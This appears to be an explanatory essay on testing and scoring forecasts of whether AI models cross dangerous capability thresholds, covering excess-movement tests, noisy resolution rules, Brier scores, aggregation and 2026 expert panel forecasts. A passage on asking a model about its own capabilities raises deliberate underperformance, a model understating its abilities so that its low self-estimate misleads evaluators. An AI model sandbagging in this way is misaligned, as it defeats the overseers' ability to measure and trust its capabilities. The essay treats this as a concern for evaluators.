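That looks suspicious, but one path proves little because rational paths vary widely. In the constant-hazard example, the squared monthly changes of a forecast that starts at 40 percent should add up to 0.24 on average. The total is only 0.014 if the crossing never happens, 0.36 if it happens in the first month, and 0.93 if it happens in the twelfth.

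A 2019 manuscript of Augenblick and Rabin's paper gives a limit on total movement that a single rational forecast exceeds at most 5 percent of the time. For a forecast that starts at 30 percent, the formula gives a limit of 2.48, so it would take about 60 swings of 20 points to reject rationality. The true limit is probably lower. For a forecast that starts at 50 percent, the formula gives 2.69, but simulations led Augenblick and Rabin to expect a limit closer to 1.31. Too little movement in a single forecast can't show that it is irrational, because a rational forecast may drift to certainty in tiny steps.

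With many questions, a developer can compare the total movement with the total fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use the normal approximation for this comparison only if the total movement is at least 3. Reaching 3 takes about 15 resolved questions that start near 30 percent. The questions should also be largely independent, but 15 questions about the same model would not be.

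Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on three large sets of forecasts:

| Source of forecasts | Movement relative to the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 3,408 people forecasting 291 world events | 20% too much |
| Betfair, a betting exchange, during sports matches | 5% too much |
| Fangraphs, an algorithm that predicts baseball games | 7% too little |

Excluding very small trades reduced the Betfair excess to about 1 percent. People who moved their forecasts too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second, which suggests a stable habit.

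Noise in the reported forecasts also produces excess movement. If each report contains an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, every update adds $2\sigma^2$ to the expected movement. With a typical error of 5 points, that is 0.005 per update, or 0.26 over 52 weekly updates. This is more than the total movement of 0.21 expected of a forecast that starts at 30 percent. A language model that gives somewhat different answers to the same question could fail the test even if its average answer were right.

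### The dispute over election forecasts

Large swings in forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election started an argument about how much a forecast should move. *Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) argues that a forecaster should treat a probability as a price at which others can buy and sell bets. If the price moved predictably, a trader could profit on average by trading with the forecaster. Taleb also claims that when the outcome is highly uncertain, the forecast should stay near 50 percent and barely move, even if the polls move a lot. In his view, the 2016 forecasts broke this rule.

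Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, accepts that forecasts should be martingales but shows that the claim that they should stay near 50 percent is wrong. In Clayton's counterexample, a candidate's support follows a random walk and the race starts even. Halfway to the election, the forecast depends on the candidate's lead relative to how much the race could still change. Doubling the volatility doubles both the typical lead and the remaining uncertainty, so their ratio stays the same. Whatever the volatility, the halfway forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

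Augenblick and Rabin's measure leads to the same conclusion. In this example, the expected movement by the halfway point is 1/12, or about 0.08, a third of the 0.25 expected over the whole race. According to Clayton, FiveThirtyEight's probability of a Clinton victory ranged from 55 to 85 percent over the last five months. One swing from 55 to 85 and back adds 0.18, and a forecast that starts at 55 percent should accumulate about 0.25, so the range alone is not evidence of a mistake.

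Clayton's defence assumes that forecasters expect about as much volatility as there is. Suppose forecasters in the random-walk example assume half the true volatility and update once, at the halfway point. They will be too confident in whoever is ahead, and their average total movement will be about 0.33 instead of 0.25. Their forecast will still be a martingale according to their own beliefs, but someone with a better estimate of the volatility could predict that the forecast will tend to move back towards 50 percent.

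Gelman and colleagues agree with Taleb that very large changes in a forecast should be unlikely, but they allow for them after big events, provided the forecast gave such events a suitable probability beforehand. They also admit that neither FiveThirtyEight's forecast for 2020 nor The Economist's was fully Bayesian, so neither should be expected to be a martingale. The Economist's forecast used current economic conditions without modelling how they might change before election day. Gelman and colleagues expect that modelling this would have lowered the probability the forecast gave Biden early in the campaign.

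A developer would make a similar mistake if it used the latest test scores to forecast whether a model would cross a threshold, without accounting for possible changes in training methods. Its forecasts would be too close to 0 or 100 percent and would later move too much.

### When to smooth a forecast

Smoothing makes a rational forecast worse. Suppose new results rightly raise a forecast from 30 to 60 percent, and the developer publishes the average of its current forecast and the last published one. It will publish 45 percent this month and, if no more news arrives, 52.5 percent next month and about 56 percent the month after. Anyone who knows the method can predict these rises, and the published figure is furthest from the current forecast just after important news.

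Smoothing can improve a noisy forecast. Suppose a forecaster's reports have a typical error of 5 points, while the underlying rational forecast typically moves by 2 points a week. The filter used earlier for checkpoint scores would give each new report a weight of 0.33 and reduce the typical error to 2.9 points. If the typical error were 1 point and the rational forecast typically moved by 4 points a week, the weight would be 0.94 and smoothing would hardly change the forecast. In either case, averaging several answers from the same day reduces noise without adding delay.

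To find out which case applies, a developer can check what usually happens after a change. If a report is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, so changes caused by noise tend to reverse. If forecasters respond too slowly, changes tend to continue. Let $Q$ be the variance of the rational forecast's changes, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $w$ the weight that a slow forecaster gives to the up-to-date forecast:

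| Forecast | Correlation between one change and the next | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, without noise | 0 | None needed |
| Rational, with independent noise | $-\sigma^2/(Q+2\sigma^2)$ | Smooth it or average several answers |
| Updated too slowly | $1-w$ | Make larger updates |

The correlation is −0.46 in the example with 5-point noise and +0.5 for the developer that publishes the average of old and new. Pure noise gives −0.5.

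With only ten changes, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction, so this test also needs many questions. The developer has to include every question, including its final jump to 0 or 100 percent. If it left out the questions where the event happened, the remaining forecasts would mostly decline steadily towards a deadline, which looks like slow updating even when the forecasts are rational.

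In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the ordinary correlation test in standard software wrongly rejected rational forecasts 67 percent of the time. The test assumes that changes are equally variable throughout, but forecasts move less when they are close to certainty. A regression with standard errors that allow for unequal variability mostly avoids the problem.

The movement test can detect some errors better than a correlation test can. In simulations with 100 questions, it detected mild overreaction to each piece of evidence 62 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a robust correlation test. Augenblick and Rabin think the correlation test is probably better at catching an overreaction that forecasters correct at the next update. Independent noise also tends to reverse at the next update, so a developer has reason to use both tests.

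*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this habit might move too far after a routine test and not far enough after a breakthrough. Smoothing every change equally would reduce the first error but worsen the second, so the developer should check updates on weak and strong evidence separately.

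### Small and frequent updates

The most accurate forecasters make small, frequent updates, which might seem to favour smoothing. Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 people who forecast independently on 481 tournament questions. They grouped the forecasters by how often and how much they usually changed their forecasts, then compared the groups' accuracy on a separate set of questions. People who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score (a measure of squared error) about a third lower than people who made large, infrequent ones.

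But Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated each person's last forecast as if all their updates had been smaller or larger. Smaller updates worsened the Brier score by up to 4 percent, while updates 20 to 30 percent larger improved it by 0.3 percent. Even people who already made small updates would have done slightly better with larger ones.

Their updates were small mostly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction. People who updated often were no more accurate than others at the start, but they were more accurate by the end. Merely re-entering an old forecast didn't help, and people who did so more often tended to be less accurate. A developer can therefore gain more by starting from good base rates and looking for evidence often than by making its updates smaller.

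Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters in the same tournament moved too much, which may seem to conflict with these results. Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement, mainly among people who made large updates. Poor first forecasts could explain both findings. Suppose someone starts at 70 percent when the evidence supports 30, then moves to 40. The 30-point change adds a lot of movement with little gain in certainty, but moving the full 40 points to 30 percent would have been better.

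These results come from forecasts of world politics, where news often arrives gradually. Atanasov and colleagues caution that the results may not apply where large shifts are far more common. The release of a much stronger AI model could be such a shift, and changing a forecast only slightly after it might be a serious mistake.

### Questions that a noisy test resolves

A forecast also depends on how the question will be settled. "Will a model's true success rate exceed 20 percent?" and "Will a model score at least 20 percent on the test?" can have very different answers.

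Suppose the true success rate on the 50 invented tasks stays at 19 percent and the standard error is 1.8 points. One test then scores at least 20 percent with probability

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{20-19}{1.8}\right) \approx 0.29$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used earlier for crossing probabilities. If the developer tests five checkpoints with this same true rate, the chance that at least one score reaches 20 percent is $1 - 0.71^5$, or about 0.82. The question would probably resolve "yes" although no model had crossed the threshold.

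The wording of the question can reduce this error:

| Rule for resolving "yes" (invented) | Chance of "yes" if the true rate is 19% | Chance of "yes" if the true rate is 21% |
|---|---|---|
| One test scores at least 20% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Any of five tests does | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| Any of five does, and a fresh test of that checkpoint confirms it | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| The average of five tests is at least 20% | 0.11 | 0.89 |

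Averaging gives the fewest false alarms here, but it could miss a real crossing if the last checkpoint were much more capable than the first four. The confirmation rule avoids that problem and still removes more than half of the false alarms. None of these rules corrects for task noise, because every test uses the same 50 tasks.

Under the rule that any of five tests is enough, the forecast should fall after each low score, even if everyone knows that the true rate is 19 percent. It starts at 82 percent, then falls to 74, 64, 49 and 29 as the first four tests fall below the line. It falls because fewer tests remain, just as it would as a deadline approached, and not because the model has changed. If the developer then announced five extra tests, the forecast should jump to about 87 percent. A good question therefore fixes the number of tests, the tasks, the harness and the method of calculation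 in advance. METR's correction of its time horizons in March 2026, for example, could have reversed the outcome of a question about them.

Some questions resolve on a company's announcement instead of a score. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI first said that it believed GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. A question on whether OpenAI would say so by 31 August would have resolved "no". Forecasters of such questions have to estimate both what the model can do and how quickly the company will reach and publish a judgment.

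## Noise in forecasts and how to score them

A forecast can also move because the forecaster answers the same question differently on different days. To measure this noise, a developer can ask the question again with the same evidence. A language model should answer in a fresh session each time so that it can't see its earlier answers. Human forecasters remember their earlier answers, so the developer has to wait before asking them again, and ideally mix the question in with many others.

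In an invented example, a model gives five estimates of the probability that a checkpoint has crossed a danger threshold: 22, 25, 28, 30 and 35 percent. Their average is 28 percent and their standard deviation is 5 points. After the next round of tests, the model gives a single estimate of 35 percent. The difference between two single estimates has a standard deviation of about 7 points even if the evidence stays the same, so this rise could easily be noise. If 35 percent were the average of five new estimates, the standard error of the change would be about 3 points, and the rise would be harder to dismiss as noise.

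Repeating a question in one wording doesn't show how much the wording affects the forecast. If three wordings, each asked five times, average 22, 28 and 34 percent, and each average has a standard error of about 2 points, most of the spread comes from the wording. Using the same wordings at every checkpoint removes much of this effect from the change between checkpoints, but the effect remains when the developer compares the forecast with a cutoff for action.

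The developer can also ask for the probability that the checkpoint has *not* crossed the threshold. If the model gives 28 percent for a crossing and 80 percent for no crossing, the two add up to 108 percent. The second answer implies a 20 percent probability of a crossing, and the average of the two estimates, 24 percent, is a reasonable compromise. If the model always overestimates the probability of whatever event it is asked about, repeating the original question would not reveal the error.

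Some rewordings change a question's meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. The institute revised the text after readers found an error involving a question about what panelists would later conclude. Such questions are easy to misread: if forecasters are sure that 60 percent of a panel will say a threshold has been crossed, the expected share is 60 percent, but the probability that a majority will say so is close to 100 percent.

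In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) from the same panel predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecasts by more than a point, 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point, and the rest stayed within a point.

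If individual changes followed a normal distribution, those shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, more than twice the average rise in either group. Some of this variation is noise, and some reflects different reactions to nine months of news. Repeating the questions within a few days would have helped to separate the two. The average change across 264 people would have a standard error of only about 0.05 points, so the panel's view probably shifted, even though one person's change is weak evidence of a real shift.

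### Checking related questions against each other

Forecasters can also contradict themselves across different questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ten logical rules. Three of them are especially useful for forecasts about capabilities:

| Rule | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not }A) = 1$ | A crossing and no crossing |
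| Consequence | If $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$ | A crossing by June and a crossing by December |
| Expected evidence | $P(A) = P(A \mid E)P(E) + P(A \mid \text{not }E)P(\text{not }E)$ | A crossing, given a high or low score next month |

The expected evidence rule is why a rational forecast's next change averages zero. A developer can check whether a forecast follows the rule by asking for all four probabilities, without waiting to see how the forecast moves.

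Small violations are inevitable with a noisy forecaster, so Paleka and colleagues measure their size by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. If the forecaster gives probability $f$ to an event and $g$ to its negation, the violation is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{f(1-g)} + \sqrt{(1-f)g}\right)$$

They count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about the value for answers of 50 percent that an event will happen and 60 percent that it won't. Answers of 28 and 80 percent give 0.009 and just pass. Answers of 2 and 90 percent give 0.033 and clearly fail, although both totals are 8 points away from 100. Scoring the last pair as worse is sensible for rare dangers, because it puts the probability of the event at both 2 and 10 percent, a fivefold difference.

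Across the forecasters in the study, violations of some rules, such as those for conditional probabilities, correlated with the Brier score at over 0.9. Violations of other rules were poor indicators of accuracy. These correlations don't show that consistency causes accuracy, because they compare different models and prompts, and a stronger model may be better at both. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules they had optimised, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The models date from 2024, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones.

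Consistency checks work best for finding unreliable answers, because passing them does not show that a forecaster is accurate. For example, a forecaster that assigns 50 percent to every question always passes the negation check.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 40 independent events a 10 percent chance, four will happen on average, but the number could easily be anywhere from one to eight.

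Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who knows that a fifth of the events in a set will happen could say 20 percent every time and be calibrated without distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell events apart. It is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is

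$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

No forecaster can avoid the term $q(1-q)$, while $(p-q)^2$ penalizes giving the wrong probability. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

A correct forecast of 10 percent gets a score as bad as 0.81 one time in ten. A single event can refute only a forecast of zero, but it can still favor one forecaster over another. If a rival had said 50 percent, the event would be five times as likely under the rival's forecast. Someone who had found the two equally credible should now give the rival's forecast about an 83 percent chance of being the right one.

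### How many questions it takes to compare forecasters

Suppose the true probability of each event is 30 percent, and one forecaster always says 30 percent while a second always says 40 percent. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by $(0.4-0.3)^2$, or 0.01. But on any one question, the second forecaster scores 0.07 worse if the event doesn't happen and 0.13 better if it does, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

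If the standard deviation is 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.01 with 80 percent power takes

$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.1}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 800$$

independent questions. An average error of 10 points is serious when a developer's cutoff for action is 10 percent, yet few organisations will ever resolve 800 questions about dangerous capabilities.

Questions about AI are also rarely independent, because a general speed-up in progress can make many of them resolve the same way. If the score differences on every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.12, 100 questions would provide only as much information as about 8 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that number above $1/0.12$, or about 8.3. A developer comparing forecasters therefore needs questions on unrelated subjects, ideally from several years.

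Evaluators can score forecasts against a later, better-informed forecast instead of waiting for outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a similar choice. Final outcomes were the least biased guide to an event's true probability but the most variable, while market forecasts made at the start were the least variable and most biased. With few resolved questions, a later forecast from a good panel could be the more informative standard, but it would hide any error the panel shares with the forecasters being scored.

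### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide forecast error into three parts. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that goes with the outcome, and noise is the part that doesn't. On the ordinary probability scale, if $\bar o$ is the share of events that happen,

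$$\text{expected Brier score} = \bar o(1-\bar o) - \text{information} + \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2$$

Their example is a researcher who flips a fair coin twice while forecasters predict whether both flips are heads:

| Forecaster | Information | Noise | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and always says 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first flip and says 0 or 50% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
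| Sees one real flip, mistakes an unrelated flip for the other, and says 0 or 100% | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The last forecaster is unbiased, since the average forecast is still 25 percent. But the noise reduces accuracy more than the information improves it, so this forecaster does worse than one who knows nothing.

Asking that forecaster again would not reveal the problem, because the same two flips would always lead to the same answer. Repeating a question therefore measures only part of the noise in this broader sense. A language model that consistently relies on an irrelevant clue can give stable answers and still be a noisy forecaster.

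Satopää and colleagues applied a fuller version of the model to forecasts of world events in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They took each person's forecast 30 days before a question resolved and estimated how much bias, information and noise contributed to the difference between groups:

| Comparison | Brier scores | Through less noise | Through less bias | Through more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
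| Individuals without and with training in probability | 0.21 and 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

The percentages are reductions relative to the first group's expected Brier score under the model, so they don't add up exactly to the observed differences. People were assigned to training and teams at random, but superforecasters were selected for their past accuracy, so the last row doesn't show the effect of an intervention. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would lower the comparison groups' Brier scores by roughly 50 percent, removing all bias would lower them by about 25 percent, and perfect information would account for the remaining 25 percent.

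About 19 percent of the events involved a change from the status quo. Someone who knew this and always forecast a 19 percent chance of change would have scored about 0.15, better than the untrained individuals. Noise can make forecasts overconfident, because random errors push some of them too close to 0 or 100 percent. The noise term may also absorb systematic errors that the model doesn't represent, although Satopää and colleagues' tests on simulated and experimental data make this less likely.

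Competition can add errors too. Shortly before questions closed, superforecasters tended to move their forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect they were trying to win. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5 percent chance but reports 0.5 percent scores slightly better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always, and may finish first. A developer that rewards only its top forecaster could encourage forecasters to understate rare dangers.

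The division may be different for language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the same method to a model trained with several scoring rules as rewards, using five answers per question. Training on the Brier score added the most information but hardly reduced noise. Training on a logarithmic score reduced noise by a comparatively large amount, while two other rules increased it, which offset part of their gains. A developer that retrains its estimating model should therefore measure the model's noise again.

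### Combining several forecasts

If one forecaster says 2 percent and another says 20, their simple average is 11 percent. Another method averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. The odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 4, which average to 1 to 14 on this scale, or about 7 percent. If the developer acts at any probability above 10 percent, it would act on the simple average but not on the log-odds average.

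The better method depends on why the forecasters disagree. If the danger depends on an unknown fact that is equally likely to make the probability 2 percent or 20 percent, then 11 percent is correct. If both forecasters have the same evidence and differ only through random errors that are symmetrical on the log-odds scale, 7 percent is the better estimate.

Log-odds averaging is sensitive to extreme answers. If four people say 20 percent and one says 0.01 percent, the log-odds average is 5 percent, compared with a simple average of 16 percent and a median of 20 percent. A single answer of zero would make the result zero whatever the others said. Satopää and colleagues avoided a similar problem by replacing forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 with 0.0001 and 0.9999. For dangerous capabilities, it is safer to use the median or limit how extreme each answer can be.

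In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) proposes removing any known bias from forecasts before combining them, because averaging forecasts that all err in the same direction preserves the error.

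An average can also be too cautious when people have different evidence. Suppose two experts start at 10 percent, and each sees a different, independent test result that raises their estimate to 30 percent. Averaging their estimates gives 30 percent, but Bayes' rule gives 62 percent for someone who has seen both results. If both experts saw the same result, 30 percent is right. Experts should therefore share their evidence before anyone combines their estimates. Five answers from one language model given the same evidence don't draw on separate evidence, so averaging them is appropriate.

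Combining forecasts also affects comparisons between people and models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports results from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world forecasting questions. A reader called it "a bit unfair" to compare one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The median is much less noisy than a typical individual's forecast, so the comparison is more useful for judging whether a model can replace the crowd than whether it forecasts better than one skilled person.

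### Asking a model about its own capabilities

A developer could ask each new checkpoint how likely it is to succeed at a dangerous task. But training can change how a model describes itself without changing what it can do. In this invented example, the developer added training against boasting between checkpoints C and D:

| Checkpoint (invented) | Measured success rate | Model's own estimate | Estimate minus measurement |
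|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 30% | +18 points |
| B | 15% | 32% | +17 points |
| C | 11% | 31% | +20 points |
| D | 16% | 14% | −2 points |
| E | 21% | 18% | −3 points |
| F | 24% | 22% | −2 points |

The model's own estimates make D look far less capable than C, but the measured rate rose by 5 points from C to D. From D to F, both columns rise by 8 points, so the estimates might still be useful for tracking change during a stage of training that doesn't affect how the model answers. The developer can only find out whether they are by continuing to measure the rate.

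Estimates for individual tasks are more informative than one overall figure. According to METR, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its overall success rate is about half, a model that predicts a 50 percent chance of success on every task gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that predicts its exact chance on each task would score at most about 0.08, because only the mixed third would leave any uncertainty. The developer can collect these estimates before the runs and score them afterward to see whether a change in training has shifted all of them or changed how well the model distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones.

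This record is a weak guide to capabilities that no task covers. A model's claim to have such a capability is a good reason to write a new task, but its denial shouldn't count as evidence of safety. A model that underperforms on purpose could also understate its abilities, so its low estimate doesn't independently confirm a low score.

On questions about AI in general, a later checkpoint's estimate can rise without any change in its own abilities, because its training data may cover newer systems. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecasting model's accuracy depends partly on when its training data ends. To keep the estimates comparable, the developer can give the same written evidence to one fixed estimating model each time.

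If the developer has to replace the estimating model, it can run the new one on the old evidence. Suppose the old model gave 30 percent for last month's evidence and the new model gives 42 percent for this month's. If the new model gives 40 percent for last month's evidence, 10 points of the 12-point increase come from changing the estimating model.

A model that is good at hacking may still be poor at judging danger. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR staff judged none of the AI evaluations designed by models to be useful. Estimating whether a capability threshold has been crossed involves similar judgments, which nobody can check automatically.

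### An expert panel's forecasts for 2026

In late 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted the best score that any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33 percent or higher.

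The median forecast was far too low, but the test is very small. A reader commented on the report that the set has 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five and the median forecast corresponds to about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The 95 percent Wilson interval for solving 5 of 15 problems is 15 to 58 percent.

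When a question is about the highest score, each additional model is also another chance for a lucky result. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve at least five of 15 independent problems about 5 percent of the time. With ten such models and independent results, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 40 percent, which forecasters should have allowed for.

The panel's record on METR's 80 percent time horizon (the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time) is less clear. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon for any model was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

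This passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months to go. The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months. If the time horizon doubled every four months from May, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December. METR's chart had no newer model by early September, and METR expanded its tasks in November, so the final answer may depend on which task suite is used. METR could also lower the May figure by 20 percent, as it did with some estimates in March, which would bring it to 2.5 hours.

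The same survey asked when a model would reach an 80 percent time horizon of 8 hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The experts also forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which implies that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to roughly two to three years. A follow-up question should explore this mismatch, although the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since the medians may come from different people and some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown.

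Measuring progress by task length may also mislead forecasters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extrapolate from a period when models were moving through the easy range could overestimate later progress.

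So far, though, most known errors have been underestimates of progress. The institute reports that in earlier research, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. A month after making forecasts for 2026, a METR researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that those on software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

If each outcome had an even and independent chance of exceeding the median forecast, all four benchmark results would exceed it about 6 percent of the time. If a single cause, such as faster AI progress overall, determined all four, the chance would be 50 percent. The results are therefore only modest evidence of a lasting bias. The institute hopes to identify its most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics. During a run of rapid progress, that group will include people who always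 expect rapid progress as well as people who forecast well. Questions on which these two kinds of forecaster disagree would help to tell them apart.
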